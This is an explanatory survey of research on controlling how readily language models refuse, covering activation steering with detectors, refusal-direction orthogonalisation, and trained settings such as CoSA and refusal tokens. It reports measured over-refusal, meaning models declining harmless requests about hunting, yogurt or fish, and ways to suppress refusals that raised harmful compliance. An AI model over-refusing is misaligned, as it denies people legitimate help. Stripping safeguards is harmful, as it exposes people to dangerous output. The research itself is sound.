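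When a prompt arrives, the program projects its activation h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and the projection. Since the projection lies along c, this is essentially the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The program adds α·v throughout the reply only if the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold θ. A grid search selects the layer and threshold that best separate the training prompts, and whether the harmful side is above or below θ. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the grid search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, with steering applied to prompts below it.

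Lee and colleagues gave a small Qwen model two prompts, one asking for a story that glorifies suicide and one asking for two countries that use the euro. With the refusal vector always on, the model refused both. Suppose the rule is again to steer when the similarity is below 0.048, and the similarities are 0.03 for the story request and 0.07 for the euro question. The story request meets the condition, so the program adds the vector and the model refuses. The euro question doesn't, so the program leaves the activations unchanged and the model answers. In the actual test, the model did answer the euro question, but it wrongly named the European Union as the first country.

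The team measured refusals on 450 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions:

| Model | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These are large gains with little downside, but the harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, not from a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest. The results show that CAST can distinguish a harmful request from an everyday one, which is easier than distinguishing it from a harmless request that sounds harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process.

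An operator can adjust both α and θ. Changing θ changes which prompts the program steers, so θ alone could be used to adjust how readily the model refuses. Lee and colleagues show that changing θ tightens or loosens the model's guardrail, but they did not explore this further.

They also combined conditions into rules, such as refusing anything that is hate speech or a request for a legal opinion, or refusing everything except health questions. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was distinct from the others. Rules that added refusals for some subjects and removed them for others tended to interfere with each other.

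### Grading the strength

CAST either applies the full vector or leaves the model alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace this switch with a score between 0 and 1 for each token at each layer. For an added vector, their method (DSAS) amounts to

h ← h + g(h)·α·v

where g(h) is the output of a logistic regression, a simple classifier that estimates how likely an activation is to come from undesired text. At α = 2, a token with a score of 0.9 gets 1.8 times the vector and a token with a score of 0.05 gets 0.1 times. The team trained each classifier on only 32 undesired and 32 neutral examples. It used the average activation of each example, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic. The operator can still set α for the whole system.

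The main tests measured toxic language, not refusal. The team chose α for each method to minimize toxicity while keeping losses in fluency and general knowledge within fixed limits. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 29.4% of continuations were toxic without steering, 14.2% with a plain vector, 11.1% with CAST and 9.8% with DSAS. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, 18.5% were toxic without steering, 4.5% with a plain vector, 14.1% with CAST and 3.5% with DSAS.

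One demonstration came closer to refusal by steering a model away from bananas, using 32 refusal sentences as examples of what to write instead. The plain vector had turned a story about an old man into computer code, but under DSAS it stayed a story. However, in the published continuations of a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model left out the bananas without refusing, and one continuation turned into nonsense about text files. It is therefore unclear how well DSAS would control refusals.

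Scoring every token may also work poorly for refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) decide once per prompt whether to steer, because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful. A detector that checked each one would keep firing and push the whole reply towards refusal.

Steering can also change only some entries of an activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) changes an entry only if it carries information about the unwanted behaviour and its current value is more typical of that behaviour than of its absence. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding this filter reduced them to 0.48%.

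*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) needs no separate score because it learns a matrix that turns each activation into its own steering vector. That vector should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the second is 0 for every benign training prompt and averages 2 for malicious ones. A matrix that multiplies the refusal vector by half the second number leaves a benign prompt at (3, 0) unchanged and adds the full vector to a malicious one at (3, 2). A prompt at (3, 1) gets half the vector, even if it is a harmless prompt of a kind missing from the training data. An operator can also scale the steering vector, and Sheng and colleagues found that benign activations stayed nearly unchanged as they increased its strength. The matrix has many more parameters than a DSAS classifier, which Ferrando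 de las Morenas and colleagues say makes it prone to overfitting on small datasets. In all three models they tested, AlphaSteer reduced toxicity less than DSAS with a plain vector.

### A trained controller

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, train a small neural network to set the strength. This controller reads the activations at the end of the prompt from the last third of the model's layers. It outputs an overall scale s and a weight w_l between 0 and 1 for each layer l, and the program adds

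s · w_l · α · d

where d is a refusal direction, computed here from the model's vectors for words such as "I'm sorry" and "Sure". Training teaches the controller to output a scale near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for benign ones. The language model itself stays frozen, and α remains free for the operator to set.

The team varied α in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured refusals on ToxicChat, a set of toxic prompts from real conversations, and had a judge compare the steered model's general answers with the original's, where 50% means no difference:

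| α | Toxic prompts refused | Win rate on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 42.1% |

Refusals rise steadily up to α = 2, while answers to general prompts barely get worse. Beyond that point, refusals increase little and the general answers get noticeably worse. However, the win rate on general prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal, and this test included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

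The layer weights' contribution is less clear. Replacing them with a uniform 0.5 cut refusals of toxic prompts from 93.0% to 71.8%, so they seem to matter. But the training loss depends only on the overall scale, so the part of the controller that produces the weights gets no direct training signal. The average weight was 0.509, close to what an untrained output of this kind would give. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the weights are trained indirectly, through features they share with the scale. The uneven weights might instead favour effective layers by chance. Training several controllers from different starting points could test this.

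### Separating over-refusal from true refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, make a model refuse less without using a detector. They compute a true-refusal direction by taking the model's average activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average for ordinary prompts. They compute an over-refusal direction the same way, from harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. The two directions overlap, so suppressing the over-refusal direction to remove mistaken refusals can also remove correct ones. In Llama 2 7B, suppressing it without adjusting for the overlap raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%.

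The solution is to subtract the overlap first. If v is the true-refusal direction, scaled to length one, and w is the over-refusal direction, the adjusted direction is

w′ = w − λ · (v · w) · v

The product v · w measures how far w extends along v, and λ sets how much of that overlap to subtract. This is orthogonalisation, which is partial when λ is below 1.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4), so the overlap is 3:

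| λ | Adjusted direction | Cosine with true refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | (1.2, 4) | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | (0.6, 4) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 |

At λ = 1, the adjusted direction is at right angles to true refusal, so suppressing it leaves the first number of every activation unchanged. At lower values, the adjusted direction still includes part of the true-refusal direction, so suppressing it makes the model more permissive about everything that resembles harm.

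In one example, a cook asked how to cut the heads off fish. At λ = 1, Llama 2 refused, because the request still resembled violence. At 0.8, it offered to help but warned that decapitation could harm the fish's health. At 0.6, it gave step-by-step instructions.

With vectors adjusted in this way, Llama 2 7B answered 65.6% of the harmless prompts in the hardest part of OR-Bench, up from 14.8%. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or about five more prompts out of 128. These rates give an increase in the sensitivity d′ from about 1.1 to 2.0, so the method seems to do more than move the threshold. However, the starting value depends on only two harmful prompts that the model originally answered. The gains were smaller for Llama 3 8B, which went from answering 27.3% of the harmless prompts to 47.6%, and for Llama 2 70B, which went from 4.7% to 30.5%. General knowledge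 and reasoning scores changed by about one point or less.

The method is applied to every prompt but affects some more than others, because suppressing a direction, unlike adding a vector, removes only as much as each activation contains. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping λ between 0.8 and 1 for most of the models, since lower values increase compliance with harmful requests. These figures are for plainly worded requests, so they don't establish how well the adjusted model resists jailbreaks.

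### Control over a single topic

An operator may also want to change refusals on one topic without affecting the rest. *Refusal Steering* tests this on Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions. These models often refuse by giving the government's position or changing the subject, without using a refusal phrase, so a second model judges whether each answer is a refusal. It labels five sampled answers to each prompt, and a weighted average of the labels gives the prompt a score from −1 to 1. The scores sort the prompts into refused and answered, and determine how much weight each one gets.

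The researchers then fit a regularised vector:

v ∝ (Σ + ρI)⁻¹ · (average h for refused prompts − average h for answered prompts)

Here Σ describes how much the activations of answered prompts vary. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks entries that vary a lot for other reasons. If two uncorrelated entries both differ by 2 between the groups, but have variances of 4 and 1, their values in the vector become about 0.5 and 2. Adding ρI, where ρ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix, increases each variance by ρ, which prevents division by a number close to zero.

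The program applies the vector to every prompt, with a negative strength to reduce refusals. The researchers measured the effect on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench:

| Qwen model | Political questions refused, before → after | Harmful requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
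| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

The 80-billion-parameter result is good evidence that one kind of refusal can change while another stays in place. The researchers suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal separately, while smaller ones merge them. But size alone doesn't guarantee that steering will change only one kind. Of the eight combinations of vector and training data they tried on the large model, seven left it refusing between 81% and 92% of the harmful requests. The successful combination used mathematics, code and everyday conversation as examples of answered prompts, in addition to questions about China. It also lowered the model's score on engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%.

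Steering the large model toward refusal was less selective. It could raise refusals of questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on other prompts, or to 72% with a modest effect. Pushing for 100% made the model refuse most general prompts as well. The researchers suggest adding a condition like CAST's for this use.

### Offering an alternative to a flat refusal

All of these methods change whether a model refuses, but a flat refusal is often not the most useful safe reply. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use a second vector to make the model explain its refusal and suggest something safe. To find this vector, they prompt the model to refuse the same harmful requests with and without an explanation and an alternative, then take the difference between the two sets of average activations. They then remove any overlap with the refusal vector, using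 the same projection as Wang and colleagues with λ = 1.

The program steers only if the prompt's activation, averaged over all layers, has a positive cosine similarity with the refusal vector. It starts with a strong refusal vector and gradually shifts towards the alternative vector. A quarter of the way through the maximum reply length, the refusal vector is at half its initial strength and the alternative vector is at 1.5 times its initial strength. The operator can set both initial strengths.

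Steering Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%, and accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 74%. However, the proportion of suggested alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives an increase in replies with a harmful alternative from about 2% to 11% of all harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, and steering brought no improvement.

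The condition checks whether the model already leans towards refusing, so it caught only 76.5% of harmful prompts in Llama. It probably misses many of the requests that the model is about to answer, where steering would matter most. ALTSTEER is therefore better suited to improving existing refusals than to adding new ones.

### When the detector is wrong

Bosco and Srinivasan measured the detector's contribution in Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model. When they steered every prompt, the model refused 86% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When they steered only the prompts that the detector flagged, it refused 12%, the same as without steering. But the detector had been trained on similar prompts. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, which the detector had not seen, the steered model refused 46.3%.

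Bosco and Srinivasan also tried returning a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired, which gave almost the same over-refusal rate (47.5%) and defended the model equally well. If an operator only wants refusals, a detector and a fixed message may be enough. Steering is worth using only if it does something the message can't, such as offering a partial answer or a safe alternative.

Detectors can also fail on prompts that have nothing to do with safety. When Kwon and colleagues ran CAST on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, because the condition matched many of the mathematics questions. Hegazy and colleagues ran it on a Llama-3.1 model of that size, and accuracy on the same benchmark fell only from 77.6% to 75.4%. The most likely explanation is that the two teams calibrated the condition differently. A threshold that separates harmful prompts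 from everyday instructions may group mathematics questions with either, so an operator needs to test the threshold on every kind of work the model will do.

This calibration takes work that a plain vector doesn't require. DSAS needs a few dozen more examples, CAST needs a search over layers and thresholds, and the controller requires training a network. A small training set reduces the work but is less likely to cover the variety of prompts that users send.

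*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) proposes weakening or switching off the steering for any prompt that differs too much from the examples used to build it. This should keep a detector built without mathematics examples from wrongly triggering the steering on mathematics questions. But it would also leave unfamiliar kinds of harmful request unsteered, so the model would have to rely on its original training for those.

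## Models trained to follow a stated safety setting

In trained conditioning, the model itself learns to apply a safety setting, so it needs no separate detector. During training, the developer gives the model many different settings and rewards it for matching each one. An operator later chooses the setting, and what the model has learnt about recognising harmful requests can affect how it applies that setting. Running the model takes little more compute than running an ordinary one.

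The setting can be numbers or a written policy in the prompt, numbers built into the weights, or a threshold on a special first token of the reply.

### Target rewards in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, train a model on prompts that state how well the reply should score. They start with a collection of prompts and replies, both good and bad. They score every reply with a separate reward model for each objective, then rescale each objective's scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They add these scores to the prompt and use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to predict the reply that received them, which requires no reinforcement learning.

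Suppose a refusal scores −0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for harmlessness, while a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1.1 and −0.9. During training, the model sees each reply's scores just before the reply itself. After many such examples, it learns what kind of reply follows which scores, so an operator who writes −0.8 and 1.2 will tend to get a refusal. Bad replies are useful in training because the model learns from them what low scores mean.

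Few replies in the original data score highly on both objectives, so Yang and colleagues have the trained model write 20,000 more. They set the target to the maximum for every objective except one, which gets a random target. They then discard any reply that scores below the 70th percentile on every objective, and continue training the model on the rest and the best of the original data.

An operator thinks in preference weights, so the program also needs a rule for turning weights into target rewards. The obvious rule makes each target proportional to its weight. Yang and colleagues instead set the target to the maximum for any objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives, and lower it in proportion below that. If both rewards run from −2 to 2, the two rules give these targets:

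| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Proportional rule | Rule in Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 2, 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

At equal weights, the proportional rule specifies a mediocre reply, and it produced worse trade-offs in both of the team's text experiments. The team's own rule is partly a heuristic. They derived it from an optimisation problem, but in the case they used, the exact solution specifies the maximum for every objective regardless of the weights. That would leave the operator nothing to adjust, so they modified the solution.

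The last row of the table shows a risk. In a weighted reward, a harmlessness weight of zero means harmlessness is ignored. Here, a zero weight becomes a request for the lowest harmlessness score in the training data, which steers the model toward a harmful reply. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could write such targets themselves, and suggest extra checks and filters.

### Preference weights in the prompt

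Target rewards are meaningful only in the units of the reward models that produced them. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead puts preference weights in the prompt. Its method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights for each training prompt, and the model writes two replies. The reward models, which aren't given the weights, score both replies. MO-ODPO then uses the weights to combine each reply's scores and labels the reply with the higher total as better.

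It updates the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β · [log π(better)/π_ref(better) − log π(worse)/π_ref(worse)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better reply more strongly than the reference model does.

Suppose one reply refuses a borderline request and scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, while another answers it and scores 0.8 and 0.4. At a helpfulness weight of 0.7, the refusal totals 0.41 and the answer 0.68, so training favours the answer. At a weight of 0.3, the totals are 0.69 and 0.52, so it favours the refusal. The preferred reply changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.45.

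This works only if the model's two replies differ enough that changing the weights can change which one is labelled as better. When both replies are similar refusals, the label rarely changes, so training gives the model little signal to follow the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes such a failure with small adapters on Llama 2 7B, where MO-ODPO's behaviour hardly varied with the weights even after extra training. The original experiments, which trained all the parameters of a larger model, produced a wide range of trade-offs.

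The developer also has to choose which weights to train the model on. Gupta and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to one. When its concentration parameter is 1, all combinations are equally likely. Lower values make it more likely that one objective gets nearly all the weight, and higher values make near-equal weights more likely. The best concentration was 1.0 for helpfulness and harmlessness but 0.7 for a summarisation task, so a developer may have to tune it again for each new set of objectives.

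### Practising the weights that a model serves worst

*Which Preferences to Train On?* introduced MAESTRO in October 2026, a method that adjusts the distribution of preference weights during training. Training on a fixed distribution optimises average performance, which can hide poor performance on some weights. Suppose 10% of the possible weights are hard for the model. An update that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard 10% raises the average by 0.8 points, so training would make that update.

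Each round of MAESTRO starts by testing the model on eight prompts. For each prompt, the program draws weights from the current distribution and adds an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Reward models then score the replies. The program converts each score to a value between 0 and 1 based on its rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger raw scores doesn't dominate, and combines these values using the weights.

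An adversary, which is a simple update rule, then moves the distribution towards weights with low combined scores. Each objective i has its own concentration κ_i:

κ_i ← κ_i · exp(−η · g_i)

Here η is a step size and g_i estimates how much the average score would rise if κ_i increased. If scores tend to be low when the harmlessness weight is high, g is negative for harmlessness, so the harmlessness concentration grows. Moving the concentrations from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the average harmlessness weight from 50% to 67%.

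The program finishes the round by drawing weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise the model's weighted reward. The adversary adjusts a whole distribution because the single worst combination can change abruptly from round to round, and training on it alone would leave the model untrained on the others.

However, the score can be low even when more training wouldn't help. Suppose the objectives are exact opposites and the model follows its weights perfectly. With 90% of the weight on harmlessness, its replies rank at 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a combined score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. At equal weights, the score is 0.5. The adversary would keep moving towards equal weights, although no training could improve the score there. This may not be a problem in practice. Among three fixed distributions,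 the one concentrated near equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

One prompt was a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained model listed deer, ducks, elk and other game. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer. An operator would hope for a reply like the second from an intermediate setting. The third is probably an over-refusal, since hunting is legal in many places.

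When harmlessness was weighted heavily, models trained on one dataset wrongly refused some requests, such as describing the health benefits of yogurt. This happened with every method tested on that data, because the reward model gave such refusals high harmlessness scores. A second reward model, not used in training, penalised them. A model that follows its setting faithfully therefore also reproduces the reward model's mistakes, and does so more strongly as the weight on that reward rises.

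MAESTRO's model also learnt something general about following the weights in its instructions. The researchers took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the instruction, asking for humour and helpfulness instead. Its replies covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as those of a model without this training. The test is fairly easy, because the model had already been trained on helpfulness.

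The model may still not have fully followed the objective weights it was given. If it ignored them, each of two objectives would contribute on average only half its reward while the KL penalty stayed the same, so halving the KL strength would compensate. Lowering the KL strength did improve the results, which suggests that the model was partly ignoring the weights. But it also let the model drift further overall from the reference model, which could explain some of the gain.

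### A written policy in the prompt

A percentage can't express a rule such as "violence is fine, but hate speech is not". *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) replaces the percentage with a safety configuration, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not write. In one example, a game developer permits fights with blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. In another, a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions rules out alcoholic drinks. When a user asked this publisher's model for a story about someone opening a bar, the model wrote a character who served juice, coffee and tea.

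The framework is called CoSA, and its training method is called CoSAlign. The team sorted training prompts into eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A training configuration allows or forbids each category, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten templates turn each combination into text, for 2,560 configurations in all.

Each training prompt appears with four configurations. One forbids every risk, one allows only some of the risks the prompt involves, one allows all of them and more, and one allows risks that overlap with the prompt's only partly or not at all. The model therefore sees the same request both when it should answer and when it should not, and only the configuration differs.

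Two versions of GPT-4o, one of which rarely refuses, write several replies to each prompt. A program then gives each reply an error score, with a small penalty for each allowed risk it contains, a medium penalty for failing to address the request, and a large penalty for each forbidden risk. Suppose these penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3, and the request is for a battle scene:

| Reply | Error if violence is allowed | Error if violence is forbidden |
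|---|---|---|
| Graphic battle scene | 0.1 | 3 |
| Battle scene without graphic violence | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

The program pairs a reply that contains no forbidden risk with one that has a higher error, and trains the model to prefer the first. The model therefore learns to prefer the graphic scene to the refusal only when the configuration allows violence. It learns to prefer the mild scene to both in either case, as long as that scene counts as addressing the request. This teaches the model to look for an acceptable partial answer, but it may also make the model tamer than a game developer wants.

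Zhang and colleagues trained on about 122,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and then with DPO. They evaluated models with the CoSA-Score, for which a judge rates each reply's helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and sets f to 1 if the reply obeys the safety configuration and −1 if it doesn't. The score is the average of h × f. A permitted answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum, a forbidden one subtracts 0.9, and a refusal adds 0. A violation therefore cancels only one equally helpful permitted answer, which is too lenient for risks where a single violation could do serious damage.

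Putting a configuration in an ordinary model's prompt isn't enough. It lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five worked examples lowered it further, to 0.222. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with worked examples but often stayed too restrictive. The table compares that model, given a configuration and five examples, with the same model after CoSAlign training. The new configurations involve weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the team had left out of the training configurations:

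| Configurations | Model | CoSA-Score | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Familiar | CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New | Five examples | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| New | CoSAlign | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training added far more permitted answers than forbidden ones, so it did more than make the model refuse less. But the rate of forbidden answers more than doubled for both familiar and new configurations, and it was higher for new ones. The DPO stage reduced such answers. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 17.2% of replies under familiar configurations were helpful but forbidden.

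GPT-4-family models labelled the training data and also judged this test, which may have inflated the results. On a separate set of 200 prompts, written by specialists and judged by one person, 77.0% of the trained model's replies were helpful and permitted, while 8.0% were helpful but forbidden. The model did worst on requests that were only partly allowed, where it had to fulfil the allowed part and leave out the rest.

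Under CoSA, only an authorised person, such as a safety expert at the game company, can submit a configuration. The model's provider reviews it, edits it if necessary, and provides access to a version of the model with that text fixed in its system prompt. This resembles OpenAI's practice of restricting GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, except that CoSA's customers all share one set of weights. The configuration is still in the same stream of text as the user's messages, which creates a security problem. Settings written as numbers in the prompt have the same problem.

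### Settings built into the weights

Two other methods combine sets of model weights according to the preference. One is Panacea, a 2024 method described in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, which uses low-rank adapters. Like the reward model PARM, Panacea uses the preference weights to set how much each of an adapter's basic matrices contributes. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, it adds 0.7 times one matrix and 0.3 times another in every layer, along with matrices that stay the same whatever the preference.

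Conditional language policies, also from 2024, keep a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and average the copies using the preference weights. The developer trains the copies together on randomly drawn blends, so training also covers the intermediate settings, unlike in plain weight averaging, where each copy is trained alone.

Neither method depends on how the model responds to a number in its prompt, and a user can't change the setting by typing. The disadvantage, as Gupta and colleagues point out, is that the program has to recombine the parameters whenever a request has different preference weights, which takes a lot of computation if every user has a different setting. They cite evidence that also writing the weights into the prompt can make the model follow them more closely.

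### A refusal token with a threshold

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) combine training with an adjustment to the model's predictions. They add two tokens to the vocabulary, one meaning "refuse" and one meaning "respond", and begin every reply in the training data with the appropriate token. The model learns to predict the right token and then write a matching reply.

When the model runs, the program reads the probability of the refuse token and applies a rule:

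refuse if p(refuse) > T

The operator chooses the threshold T between 0 and 1. If three prompts have refusal probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, the model refuses only the last one at T = 0.5 and the last two at T = 0.1. When the refuse token and its alternative have nearly all the probability, the rule is the same as adding a constant to the refuse token's logit, which is ln 9, or about 2.2, at T = 0.1.

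Lowering T from 1 to 0 traces a curve of correct refusals against false ones. In signal detection theory, T sets the criterion, and training determines the sensitivity. Jain and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on CoCoNot, which contains requests that a model should decline for many reasons and borderline requests that it should answer. With a single refuse token and ordinary sampling, the model wrongly refused 13.3% of the borderline requests. At T = 0.1, it wrongly refused 22.8%, while correct refusals of incomplete questions rose from 90.7% to 95%. The test could show little improvement on harmful requests, because the model already refused 99.5% of those.

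XSTest provides better evidence. The model refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 16.4% of the safe ones. With the refuse token switched off (T = 1), those rates fell to 63.5% and 5.6%. Sensitivity (d′) dropped from about 2.3 to 1.9, a difference that could be chance, so the token mainly moves the threshold. Because the model still refused some prompts at T = 1, T can't remove refusals completely. In the CoCoNot test, the model still refused after about 14% of respond tokens and answered after about 3% of refuse tokens.

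A refusal can also be more useful than compliance. Asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model at a low threshold corrected the mistake and named H. G. Wells as the author. At a high threshold, it replied that Orwell had written it in 1952.

Jain and colleagues also trained a model with five refuse tokens, one for each type of request in CoCoNot. This lets an operator change one kind of refusal without affecting the others much. Setting T = 0.1 for two of the types, questions that treat the model as a person and questions with no definite answer, changed the refusal rates as follows:

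| Type of request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Has no definite answer | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| Harmful | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Borderline, should be answered | 11.6% | 11.9% |

The control is less precise where the types overlap. Switching off the token for questions that treat the model as a person had little effect, because the model often declined for another reason. For example, it could refuse a request for stock tips because it lacked current prices or because financial advice can be risky.

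Much of the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse comes from borderline examples in the training data. When Jain and colleagues trained the single-token model on about 10,000 refusals without any borderline examples, it wrongly refused 32.9% of the borderline test requests. Adding about 1,000 borderline examples cut this to 13.3%, although correct refusals of incomplete questions also fell, from 96.4% to 90.7%.

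In another experiment, a model trained to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know also began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. It stopped doing so when an equal number of answerable questions about dated events were added to the training data. A developer who trains only on refusals may therefore produce a token that doesn't separate the questions a model should refuse from those it should answer, whatever the threshold.

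### What each method requires from the developer

The methods differ in the preparation they need and in what counts as a new setting:

| Method | Main training material | What works without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Existing replies, scored for each objective | New target rewards |
| MO-ODPO | Prompts and a reward model for each objective | New preference weights |
| MAESTRO | Prompts and a reward model for each objective | New preference weights and, to some extent, new objectives |
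| Panacea, conditional language policies | Prompts and a reward model for each objective | New preference weights |
| CoSA | Prompts with risk labels, and replies judged under many configurations | New written policies, less reliably if they cover new risks |
| Refusal tokens | Labelled refusals and borderline examples | New thresholds for the trained types of refusal |

Each method needs one trained model instead of one for every setting, though Panacea and conditional language policies keep some parameters for each objective. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU hours, including two rounds of new replies, compared with 1,477 hours to train five separate models by reinforcement learning.

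Refusal tokens require the smallest change to a developer's usual process, since the developer only adds a label to each reply during supervised fine-tuning. CoSA requires the most new data, but its settings can express distinctions that the developer didn't anticipate. The other methods mostly limit the operator to the objectives for which the developer had reward models. Adding another objective to Rewards-in-Context, for example, requires scoring the data again and retraining.

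None of the numerical settings directly gives a refusal rate. A harmlessness weight of 0.3 sets the balance between two reward models, not the share of borderline requests that the model will refuse. Even the refuse token's probability differed from the actual refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, and by 23 after a standard calibration correction. An operator therefore has to measure the effect of each setting on test prompts. This takes the least computation with refusal tokens, because the operator can run the model once per prompt, record the refuse token's probability, and compare many thresholds without generating any replies.

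## Which methods give the better trade-off

The most direct way to get a chosen balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is to train a model for exactly that balance. Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) combines the reward models in the chosen proportions and trains on the result. MODPO avoids reinforcement learning. It takes a model already trained for one objective, recovers that objective's reward from the model's probabilities, and adds it to the DPO loss for the other objective. Both methods need a new training run for every balance, but researchers use them as a benchmark for what methods that adjust the balance without retraining could achieve. Rewarded Soups, a baseline that needs less training, trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the preference weights.

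### Mixing predictions or averaging parameters

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding (MOD) with Rewarded Soups, MORLHF and MODPO. On Llama 2 7B, MOD gave a better trade-off than Rewarded Soups for every pair drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups. MOD did worse than MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humour. In a safety test on Alpaca-7B, with one model trained to give better replies and another to give safer ones, MOD generally beat Rewarded Soups and did slightly worse than MODPO.

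On a summarisation task, MOD's front was generally above even MORLHF's. This is odd, because MOD approximates the policy that MORLHF trains towards. MORLHF's training may not have reached its optimum, or MOD may have drifted further from the reference model. The plots show only reward, so a method that drifts further can look better. Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's divergence directly, but they offer sample replies as evidence that MOD stayed close to the reference model.

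Averaging parameters takes less compute to run than mixing predictions, but it relies on the assumption that some average of the single-objective models is the best model for any given blend of rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail. For nearly every penalty in the f-divergence family, including KL, there is a network, a set of rewards and a choice of preference weights for which no average is optimal.

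Averaging two models' parameters can miss the optimal policy even when the network has a single parameter θ. Suppose a reply can start with "Sorry", "Sure" or "It", and the network gives these words logits of 0, θ and θ². Training for helpfulness sets θ to 1, and training for harmlessness sets it to −1, so the two models' logits are (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). At equal preference weights, the optimal policy averages these logits to (0, 0, 1), which gives "It" a probability of 58%. Averaging the parameters gives θ = 0 and a probability of 33% for each word. Averaging them in other proportions doesn't help, because the optimal policy makes "Sorry" and "Sure" equally likely, which requires θ = 0.

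The theorem shows only that averaging can fail. If the models are identical except for a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives the same logits as MOD.

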